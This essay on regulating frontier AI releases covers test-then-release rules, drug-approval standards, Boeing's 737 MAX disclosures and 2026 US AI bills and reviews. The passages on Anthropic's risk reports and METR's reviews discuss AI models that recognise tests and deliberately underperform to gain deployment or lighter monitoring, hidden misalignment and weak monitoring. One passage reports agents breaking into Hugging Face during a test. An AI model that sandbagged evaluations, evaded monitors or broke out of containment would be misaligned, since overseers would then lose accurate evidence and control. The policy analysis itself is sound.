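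The regulator could instead tax each release in advance and adjust the rate to the developer's beliefs. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this would produce the best outcome if the regulator could observe those beliefs. Asking developers what they believe wouldn't work, because optimistic developers would face a higher tax and so would pretend to be pessimistic.

Their alternative is a rule with two stages:

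1. If the expected benefits exceed the expected harms, the regulator allows full release. Otherwise, it allows a limited test and sets the maximum number of users.
2. After seeing the results, it either allows full release or orders the developer to withdraw the model.

In the second stage, a tax could work equally well, since the regulator could charge nothing for a beneficial model and take all the revenue from a harmful one. The two-stage rule's advantage comes from limiting the size of the test. A single tax rate leads more optimistic developers to run larger tests. Under a limit, they all run tests of the same size, because every developer in the analysis is at least as optimistic as the regulator and so wants to test on at least as many users as the limit allows. The regulator therefore doesn't need to know how optimistic each developer is.

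Suppose the regulator is setting the limit on test users for a model with 100 million potential users. Learning the model's effects would be worth $1 million to society, and each test user causes a net expected loss of $1. The chance that a test reveals the effects rises with the square root of the number of users, from 50% at 250,000 users to 100% at a million. The best test has 250,000 users and produces an expected $500,000 of information at a cost of $250,000. A developer that thought the information was worth $1.5 million would want about 560,000 users, which would reduce the net gain, using the regulator's valuation, from $250,000 to about $188,000.

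Guerreiro and colleagues note that a developer may sometimes limit a release voluntarily. Their example is Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026, which they say was designed to gather information about risks before wider deployment. In their model, an unregulated developer also tests, but on more people than society would want.

The two-stage rule doesn't require the regulator to commit to anything in advance, because by the second stage the regulator wants to withdraw a harmful model anyway. The rule also works when developers can't pay for all the harm they cause. When taxes can't exceed sales revenue, by contrast, charges for actual harm no longer produce the best outcome, and taxes set in advance lead to tests that are too large.

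The rule depends heavily on being able to reverse a release. A developer can't recall a model once it has published the weights. If the first release is permanent, the regulator has to approve or forbid the model based on what it already expects. A limited test may also miss a rare catastrophe, since 250,000 ordinary users may not include anyone who would try to make a pathogen.

The test in this model gives both sides information that neither had. Guerreiro and colleagues say that getting a developer to reveal what it already knows is not their central problem. They expect charges for actual harm to work relatively well when developers know much more than the regulator, disagreement is limited and courts can enforce payment. The developer in the numerical example knows more than the regulator, but courts may still be unable to collect enough after a disaster.

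In an earlier version of the paper, from 2023, Guerreiro and colleagues reached a different answer. They found that neither approval nor mandatory testing was enough to produce the best outcome, and that testing combined with liability came close when tests were cheap. The case for relying on approval and testing alone therefore depends on how one models the problem.

Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, also find a role for combining these tools. They study companies that test a product, launch it and keep learning about it after launch. If a good product brings little benefit to others, the regulator should set the approval and withdrawal standards it would choose if it also controlled the testing, and use liability to discourage excessive testing. If a good product brings large benefits to others, as a vaccine does, liability makes companies give up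 too soon, so the regulator should drop liability and make approval easier. A developer could use that argument to ask for protection from lawsuits, but it would have to show that its model brings large benefits to others, not just profits.

### Who pays for evidence and who sets the standard

Drug companies pay for most of the trials that regulators use to judge drugs, much as AI developers pay for many tests of their own models. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, ask how a regulator should set its standard when someone else pays for the research it benefits from.

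They compare three arrangements, which roughly match the history of drug regulation in the United States. In the early 20th century, companies decided when they had tested a drug enough, and doctors chose whether to use it. After Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine containing a toxic solvent, caused about 106 deaths, a 1938 law required companies to submit safety data before selling a drug. The FDA gradually gained the power to demand more evidence. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects in Europe and Canada, amendments to the law helped lead to the current system, in which the FDA sets its standards before research begins.

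In Henry and Ottaviani's model, a product is either good or bad, and at first nobody knows which. The company wants approval either way. It pays for tests, and each result raises or lowers the shared estimate of the probability that the product is good. The company gives up when the estimate falls so low that further testing isn't worth the cost, and a stricter approval standard makes it give up sooner.

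Suppose 40% of AI models are safe. The reviewer gains 1 by approving a safe model and loses 1 by approving a dangerous one. Neither side minds delay. Testing is expensive enough that a developer facing a 90% standard spends, on average, 18% of what approval is worth to it.

| Confidence required that the model is safe | Confidence at which the developer gives up | Models approved | Reviewer's payoff |
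|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 78% | 0 |
| 80% | 10% | 42% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 14% | 35% | 0.28 |
| 99% | 23% | 22% | 0.22 |
| 99.9% | 38% | 3% | 0.03 |

If the developer decides when to apply for approval and the reviewer can only approve or block, the developer stops testing as soon as the estimate reaches 50%. The reviewer is then indifferent between approving and blocking, and gains nothing from the tests. The outcome is the same when a developer designs its own test.

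Being able to demand more evidence doesn't necessarily help the reviewer. When the estimate reaches 90%, 95% or even 99%, the reviewer would still rather see another test, since testing is no burden to it. A developer that expects this won't start testing, so in this example a reviewer that can't commit to a standard gets nothing. By committing to about 90%, it can get 0.28 of the 0.40 it would get if it knew which models were safe. If delay harmed the reviewer, it would eventually approve without a commitment, but its standard would still be stricter than is best for it.

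Henry and Ottaviani prove more generally that a reviewer should commit to a more lenient standard than it would choose without commitment. Relaxing the standard slightly does the reviewer little harm, and the developer then keeps testing for longer when early results are bad. The developer also gains from this commitment.

Whether commitment is best for society depends on the cost of tests and delay. When these costs are negligible, a reviewer that commits gets full information and makes no mistakes. When they are large, society may do better by letting the company decide when to apply, because companies then give up on fewer good products. This comparison counts the company's profits as part of society's gain. A reviewer worried about an irreversible disaster would give more weight to the harmful products that get through when the company decides.

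The best standard may also change as results come in. Henry and Ottaviani describe work by McClellan (2017), who found that the regulator does best by promising to lower its standard if the results are poor, so that the company doesn't give up. A safety reviewer would find that promise hard to defend in public, because it means accepting weaker evidence for a model that has tested badly.

These results assume that the company starts out knowing no more than the reviewer. Carpenter and Ting dropped that assumption in a 2007 model, where a company has private information about its product's quality and can signal that quality through when it submits the product for approval. Henry and Ottaviani's analysis does allow the company to see test results privately and choose whether to show them, as long as the results are verifiable and the reviewer can observe how long the research lasted.

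## Boeing's reports on the 737 MAX flight-control system

Between 2012 and 2017, Boeing sought approval from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for the 737 MAX, a new version of its best-selling airliner. The FAA could refuse to certify the aircraft, but it relied heavily on Boeing's account of how it worked. The FAA officials who decided how much training pilots would need received a false account of one piece of software, which later played a part in two crashes that killed 346 people. Official investigations, Boeing's internal emails and the facts Boeing admitted in a criminal settlement show what the company reported, to whom and when.

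### What the software did

Boeing began developing the MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. Its larger engines didn't fit in the old position under the wings, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up. This made the nose tend to rise during a *wind-up turn*, a sharp, high-speed corkscrew that test pilots fly for certification but airline pilots shouldn't encounter. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail.

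In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful. The figures below come from the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote, and the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, the settlement Boeing signed in 2021.

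| | Original design | Design after March 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Most that MCAS could move the stabiliser | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| Speeds at which it could act | Mach 0.6 to 0.8 | Mach 0.2 to 0.8 |
| When it could act | High-speed wind-up turns | Nearly any speed, including around takeoff and landing, if the nose seemed too high |

MCAS used one sensor at a time to measure the angle of the nose, although the aircraft had two. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had built a safer version for a US Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors, acted only once per activation and switched off when the pilot pulled back on the stick.

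In a simulator session in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of the system and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing's later documents gave about four seconds as a typical reaction time. The House Transportation Committee found that Boeing never gave the FAA the ten-second result, and that no rule specifically required it to.

### Why Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training

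When a manufacturer updates an aircraft, the FAA decides how much extra training pilots of the older version need, on a scale from Level A to Level E. Pilots can complete Level B training on a tablet in a few hours. Level D generally requires a full-flight simulator, which costs millions of dollars, and pilots can't fly passengers while they train. So an airline that already flew 737s would save a lot by choosing the MAX over a new Airbus, as long as the FAA required no more than Level B.

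Boeing made Level B a design objective. In 2014, its chief technical pilot for the MAX, Mark Forkner, wrote that colleagues would blame him for costing Boeing "tens of millions of dollars" if it lost Level B. Boeing later put the cost of simulator training at $243.6 million.

MCAS threatened that objective because it was new to commercial aircraft. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees worried that emphasising its novelty could mean "greater certification and training impact". They decided to keep using the name MCAS internally but describe it to outsiders as an addition to *speed trim*, an existing system that also moved the stabiliser. The minutes show that they chose this description, which was technically accurate, to avoid extra scrutiny and training.

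### Who at the FAA knew about the change

One part of the FAA judged whether the aircraft was airworthy. Another, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, set the training level and decided what pilots' manuals had to cover. Boeing had separate teams reporting to each.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2015 | Boeing tells the training group that MCAS acts only in high-speed wind-up turns, which is true at the time |
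| 30 March 2016 | Boeing's programme leaders approve the more powerful design. Hours later, Forkner asks the training group to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the flight manual, and an official who doesn't know about the change agrees |
| August 2016 | The training group provisionally sets Level B, assuming no significant changes to the aircraft |
| 15 November 2016 | Forkner encounters MCAS at low speed in a simulator and discusses it with a colleague |
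| November 2016 and January 2017 | Forkner asks the training group to delete MCAS from its report because it acts outside normal flight |
| March 2017 | The FAA certifies the aircraft |
| July 2017 | The training group publishes its report, which requires Level B and omits MCAS |
| After the crash in October 2018 | The training group learns about the change |

The House committee couldn't establish whether Forkner knew about the new design when he made the request in March. In the November chat, he wrote that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". His colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told them. In the settlement, Boeing admitted that the two pilots knew about the training group's mistake from then on and deliberately left it uncorrected.

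Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, reported that FAA test pilots knew about the change in the summer of 2016. Boeing admitted withholding it from the training group but maintained that it had told the airworthiness side. Within the airworthiness side, according to Courthouse News, flight-test staff knew about the change, but certification engineers told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they didn't. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* quotes the inspector general's finding that Boeing submitted no certification documents detailing the change. An international review team also found that Boeing had not updated its preliminary safety assessment to include low-speed operation.

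### Delegated certification

The FAA lets approved manufacturers do much of its checking. Under *delegated certification*, some of a manufacturer's employees act as the FAA's authorised representatives and decide whether parts of the design meet FAA rules. They are supposed to put the FAA's interests first, but the manufacturer still pays them. Unlike the full delegation in the access example, this arrangement left the final decision on certifying the aircraft with the FAA.

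By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It initially kept the right to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016, it accepted a version of one and delegated further approval to Boeing. In January 2017, it rejected a version of the other because some information needed correcting, and delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

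Delegation meant that people who understood the software could spot problems, but they passed their concerns to colleagues at Boeing. In December 2015, one authorised representative asked whether a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS. In June 2016, the same engineer raised concerns after a test pilot found MCAS working against him during a low-speed manoeuvre. Boeing's experts decided no redesign was needed because pilots could handle a failure with familiar techniques. Another representative had approved the 2013 plan to describe MCAS as an addition to speed trim.

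The FAA might have missed the danger even if it had reviewed the files itself. After the first crash, FAA reviewers concluded that an independent reader couldn't have understood the whole system from the safety assessment alone. The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG) found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that weaknesses in that process had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. An unfinished FAA review also found gaps in Boeing's information but no breach of the rules.

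### The crashes and the criminal case

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 led MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another faulty reading triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed, killing all 157 people on board. Pilots could stop MCAS by cutting power to the stabiliser. An off-duty pilot had helped another crew do this on the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed, but that flight's captain didn't record it in the maintenance log. MCAS was not the only factor, and investigators also examined maintenance and crew performance.

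The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after every other aviation authority had done so, and let it fly again in November 2020. Boeing changed MCAS to use both sensors and stopped it from activating repeatedly. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that, even after the grounding, Boeing improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States but agreed not to prosecute if the company met certain conditions for three years. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, made up of a $243.6 million fine, $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families. The airlines' share included compensation Boeing had already paid them.

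Prosecutors also charged Forkner with fraud. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had kept the change from him and that he was a scapegoat. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022.

In 2024, prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the settlement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal. The Justice Department then dropped its demand for a guilty plea. Under a new agreement in 2025, Boeing agreed to pay another fine of $243.6 million and $444.5 million more to the families, and to spend $455 million on compliance and safety. Reuters' *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) reports that O'Connor thought the agreement failed to secure enough accountability but concluded that he had no power to block it. He dismissed the charge in November 2025.

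Families of the victims appealed, arguing that prosecutors hadn't properly consulted them. According to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026), Boeing's lawyer told the court that more than 60 other families supported the agreement. The court rejected the appeal in March 2026 and refused a rehearing in May. Civil claims continued, and in August a jury awarded $29 million to the family of an Ethiopian Airlines passenger.

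### Concealment or poor communication?

Boeing told the House committee in 2020 that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to regulators by name and had called it new. It also noted that FAA staff had seen the more powerful version in flight tests. When Boeing settled the criminal case, it attributed the offence to two former employees. The Justice Department broadly agreed, finding that the misconduct wasn't widespread and that senior managers hadn't facilitated it.

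Boeing's critics think this account is too narrow. The *Proposed Alternative Statement of Facts* (2024) from the victims' families calls the agreed facts limited and adds many more. The House committee's staff blamed a lack of openness by Boeing's management and weak supervision by the FAA, but found it difficult to know whether Boeing meant to deceive anyone when it removed MCAS from the manuals and did not share the simulator result.

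The evidence suggests both deliberate framing and poor communication. The 2013 minutes are good evidence that employees chose a description to avoid scrutiny, but they date from three years before the redesign and don't show that anyone planned to hide it. Employees could have failed to tell the training group about the redesign between March and November 2016 because teams communicated poorly, since others at Boeing were showing the new version to FAA test pilots.

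The silence after November is harder to explain as an accident. Boeing admitted that it was intentional, but did so in a settlement that let the company avoid a trial and put the blame on only two employees. The one jury that considered the chief technical pilot's conduct acquitted him. That verdict means prosecutors didn't prove his guilt beyond reasonable doubt, not that the training group had accurate information.

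### How the record fits the theory

Boeing's description of MCAS as an addition to speed trim was close to cheap talk. Boeing could use the same phrase for a minor adjustment or for powerful new software, so the FAA could learn little from it about the danger. The description also resembled the label on Grossman's box of apples, which could be vague but not false. A sceptical reader would have asked why Boeing hadn't stated the system's limits, but the FAA gave MCAS little attention.

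The claim that MCAS acted only outside normal flight was different, because the FAA could have checked it. The answer was in Boeing's design documents, and the FAA's own test pilots knew it. The training group could have found out by asking them, or by asking Boeing for the current speed range, before publishing its report. The original briefing had also been true, but Boeing later changed the system, whereas the developer in the numerical example reports on a model that doesn't change. When a system can change after it is reported on, the reviewer needs the developer to have a duty to update its report as well as a duty to tell the truth.

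Boeing withheld the ten-second simulator result, which was hard evidence. The FAA didn't know the result existed, so it couldn't infer from Boeing's silence that the result was bad.

Boeing's reports had a second audience in the airlines, which wanted the MAX to need little new training. The claim that it needed little pleased them and also helped Boeing with the FAA, so they gave Boeing no reason to be more honest. Investors can give an AI developer such a reason because they want to hear that its model is strong.

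The expected penalty was also a weak deterrent. The 2021 fine equalled Boeing's estimate of its savings from avoiding simulator training, and a fine equal to the gain deters a company only if it is sure it will be caught. With the second fine added, the company would have to believe it had at least a 50% chance of being caught, and even with the full $2.5 billion, a chance of about 10%. Most of that sum compensated airlines for a grounding that might never have happened without the crashes, and the training group had gone more than two years without discovering its mistake.

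Boeing would need the FAA's approval for later aircraft, but this gave it only a weak incentive to be honest, because the FAA could hardly refuse to trust the country's only maker of large airliners forever. Individual employees had even less incentive. Forkner expected immediate blame if Boeing lost Level B, while any punishment for misleading the FAA was remote and uncertain.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

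Boeing's engineers chose the 2.5-degree limit and wrote it down, so a regulator could have found it in the right document. An AI developer's records may not contain any such limit, so better access to documents would have helped the FAA more than it would help an AI reviewer. MCAS also couldn't deliberately underperform during a test, as an AI model might.

Boeing and AI developers also have different commercial incentives. Airlines didn't want a more powerful MCAS for its own sake, and Boeing lost no sales by playing it down. Capability is much of what an AI developer sells, so the developer has more reason than Boeing had to advertise capabilities that would worry a safety reviewer.

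The harm from MCAS was also relatively easy to trace. Two new aircraft crashed within five months, investigators identified the software's role, and authorities could ground the fleet. An AI model might contribute to a cyberattack without leaving such clear evidence. A safety reviewer might therefore never get the kind of evidence that exposed Boeing's report, or might get it only after the developer has published the model's weights.

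## Frontier AI risk reports and the power to block a model

As of December 2026, no US federal law requires an AI developer to get permission before releasing a model, whereas Boeing couldn't deliver the 737 MAX to airlines until the FAA had certified it. The government has used export controls to hold some models back, but the developer usually decides whether to release a model, under a policy it wrote, and outsiders can check only what it shows them. Several bills in Congress would change this. They differ over who could block a model and how much that reviewer would have to prove first.

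### Thresholds that the developer sets

Leading developers publish safety frameworks that list dangerous capabilities, set a threshold for each and describe what the company will do if a model crosses one. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains the third version, under which Anthropic publishes a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months and keeps a roadmap of planned safety work. Before a large advance in capability, senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors, can each object, but nobody outside the company's governance has a veto.

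Anthropic can rewrite the policy at any time. Mowshowitz considers it a plan rather than a set of commitments, and thinks the move to the third version broke promises that people had relied on. He writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the third version as necessary for flexibility. Between its previous report and the *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the company updated two thresholds, one for AI that automates AI research and one for help with new biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reason to move a threshold as it learns more about a danger, but if it can do so after seeing the results, outsiders can't rely on the threshold as they could on a rule fixed in advance.

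The August decision about AI research was close. In the public version of its report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI that hadn't yet reached a factor of two. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compared this with a private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". In September, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document describing the model's tests and risks. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times there, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

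The public statement in August that the speed-up was below two was consistent with the private estimate, which was just below two. But it left out how close to two the estimate was and how uncertain it was. Someone who read only the public statement could reasonably have imagined a speed-up of 1.3.

This arrangement is closest to full delegation. The developer doesn't need outside approval, so it has none to gain by understating a capability, but a low estimate can spare it the safeguards its own policy would require. The developer can also have reasons to delay a release. Amodei says that Anthropic had models of the Mythos class, its most capable, in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. The company gave up part of a several-month lead, which makes the delay a costly signal, though Amodei concedes that a critic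 could find an ulterior motive for it.

### A reviewer without a veto

In October 2026, METR published its review of the August report's section on misalignment, meaning AI models that pursue aims their developer didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on the internal version of the report, which gave them more information than the public had but was still Anthropic's own account.

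Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

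Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It also claims that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that it would probably prevent much of the harm if such misalignment occurred. If the first claim holds, the others matter less, because even a badly misaligned model couldn't do much. But the first claim puts an upper limit on capability, and tests can't establish that limit when a model can hide what it can do. Anthropic also has to check the limit again for each stronger model.

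Anthropic acknowledges much of this. It lists among the limitations of its own analysis that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that capabilities may change suddenly as models grow. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the company also accepts that models may recognise tests more often than its researchers can detect. A model that recognises a test might underperform to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce the monitoring it faces.

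The public version of the report left out some examples that METR had seen. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A company that wanted readers to have an accurate picture might still withhold examples of how monitoring fails, because they could help a person or a model evade it. The omission therefore doesn't show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. The report can also be inadequate because nobody yet knows how to rule out misalignment.

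Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. But if a company can veto reviews it dislikes, the published ones may be more favourable than the unpublished ones, as was the case with drug trials. So readers would need to know how many reviews the company had commissioned.

### Better access, with redactions

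METR had much better access for its next review. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR examined Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed its staff. METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to models and let it use them for free.

METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 5 November 2026. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold for AI research. Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It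 concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who read the findings, went further and thought that the company had crossed the threshold. METR estimated that the recent pace of improvement was about twice the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. With that much uncertainty, a company and its reviewer could look at the same data and disagree in good faith about whether the company had crossed the threshold.

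This time, Anthropic redacted a good deal, including some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show others how to go faster. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

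Under the November terms, METR could at least tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on it. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, unlike the investors who can't tell whether a silent manager has any news. But they still can't treat every redaction as bad news, because that inference works only if the developer has no other reason to withhold evidence, and Anthropic had at least two.

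A reviewer without a veto can still change a report. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. METR then updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version. Because METR couldn't stop a release, the pressure on Anthropic came from publication.

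A developer gains less by understating a capability to a reviewer that cannot block its model than to one that can. Understatement may spare the developer criticism, but no approval depends on the answer. This may be part of why Anthropic gave METR so much access. Without the power to block a model, METR also keeps that access only as long as the company wants it to. In September, Amodei proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that Anthropic offered evaluators desks, badges and laptops, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly made the same commitment. Evaluators who work inside a company may hear about results that the company would never have put in a report.

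### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's executive order on advanced AI security requires agencies to develop a voluntary framework for government testing. Developers could give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, notes that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

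The model itself is what theory calls hard evidence, which the developer can show or withhold. A sceptical government could treat a refusal as a bad sign, but the order gives it no power to act on that suspicion. A developer that takes part can gain from understating its model's capabilities if this leads testers to spend their 30 days examining other capabilities.

The government has other powers, however. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic in June requiring export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. According to Mills, the United States had never before applied export controls directly to a model's weights. In July, the Financial Times journalist Joe Miller wrote that the White House was using emergency powers to stall the most advanced models (quoted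 in Mowshowitz, *AI #176 Part 2*).

If a developer doesn't know the reviewer's threshold, volunteering an alarming result might lead to an order it can't predict, so it has a reason to keep quiet. This uncertainty can also lead a developer to design a stricter test, but it helps less when the developer can decide whether to take part at all.

### Review before release

The American AI Security Act would replace the voluntary route with a compulsory one. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026, and the House referred it to its Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. According to MeriTalk, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model, and to information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before first releasing the model or deploying a substantially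 modified version. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

The review would last 30 days, and the NSA could extend it once by another 30. The developer could generally deploy only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. But if the government didn't finish the review in time, the developer could deploy anyway.

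This is the yes-or-no veto from the numerical example, with a reviewer that can run its own tests. The NSA can also ask for changes, so it may restrict a model instead of blocking it. The developer would gain the most from understating the model's capabilities here, because a low estimate could bring approval or lighter conditions. Whether understating worked would depend on how well the NSA could elicit those capabilities in one or two months.

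The deadline rule matters too. In the numerical example, a reviewer that sees θ gets 0.08, while one that lets every model through gets −0.10. If the reviewer finishes a share r of its reviews and the rest of the models go ahead without one, its expected payoff is

0.08r − 0.10(1 − r),

which is positive only if r is above 5/9. Finishing 90% of reviews gives it 0.062. A missed deadline costs nothing when the model is safe, since the reviewer would have approved it anyway, so the whole loss comes from dangerous models. Their developers are also the ones with a reason to answer questions slowly. A rule that stopped the clock while the NSA waited for information would weaken that incentive.

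The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. A developer that refused to take part, or to hand over requested material such as code and weights, could not deploy its model and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. But the department could not block a cooperating developer's model, even after a bad result. A developer would therefore gain little immediately by understating its model's capabilities, though the results would inform the permanent rules that the department would have to recommend to Congress. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and has not become law.

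### Outside verification and emergency orders

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill written by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, doesn't make developers wait for approval. The two had published a much broader draft in June. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, that draft would have had a Commerce Department centre write voluntary standards and evaluate AI systems.

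Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a developer's duties grow with its size. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on its tests and their results when it deploys the model. Larger developers must also publish a safety framework with thresholds they choose, and hire an auditor to check each year whether they have followed it. The largest, which have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, must hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department.

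The verifier assesses whether the company follows its framework and practices and whether they are good enough. It can see unredacted records and question staff. At least every six months, it sends its assessment to the company and the government at the same time, so the company can't edit or suppress it first. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is close to the one in the numerical example, where the reviewer approves when t is greater than θ.

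If the verifier finds the safeguards inadequate, the bill requires the company to describe what it will do about the problem, but not to withdraw the model. Only the Secretary of Commerce can stop the model, and only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, serious misconduct by an AI without meaningful human oversight, or an AI that escapes control.

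The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, without warning if the danger was too imminent to give any. It would last at most 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it with a new finding. An order could cover a model's development and its use inside the company as well as its release. Violating an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could face ten years in prison.

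The gap between these two standards could be large. Suppose the reviewer sees every model's capability level and wants to block those above 0.4, but can prove an imminent catastrophe only for those above 0.8. The remaining 80% of models average 0.4, so despite its perfect information, the reviewer gets a payoff of 0, the same as if it blocked every model.

The bill's rules on false statements would cover some of what went wrong at Boeing. A developer could not knowingly state something inaccurate or convey a false impression in its deployment report, so a technically correct but misleading description could be a violation. If the company's statements to the government about its corrective actions became inaccurate, the verifier would have to report this within seven days of finding out. Boeing had no such outside party to correct its description of MCAS after the redesign.

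The bill makes an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. This protects developers that test carefully and miss something. But the ban covers only statements a developer knows to be false, so it does little about capabilities the developer hasn't looked for.

The fine may also be too small. It is at most $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Suppose a false report is worth $1 billion to a developer, and there is a 20% chance that someone discovers it after the developer has earned the money. Deterring the lie would take a fine of $5 billion. At the maximum rate, a single false statement would have to stand for 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years, to incur that much. A court order or the loss of customers might deter such a company more.

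Verifiers would have mixed incentives. The developer chooses its verifier and would normally pay it, as Boeing paid the employees who acted for the FAA. However, the government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. That gives verifiers a reason to report problems, including some that aren't serious. The bill also makes them immune from most lawsuits, which gives them less reason to be careful.

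The FRONTIER Act is therefore closest to the arrangement with audits and fines. A developer could avoid costly recommendations and lower the chance of an emergency order by understating a capability. It wouldn't need the low estimate to win approval, because it could deploy without approval.

*Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in late August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to amend and vote on the bill in September. He also wanted to add rules on containing AI models, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. The bill has not become law.

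### The bill that Anthropic drafted

Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes it as an early, private draft. The bill would require developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports, and report major incidents. Outside evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department, review each developer regularly, and report any imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill within 72 hours.

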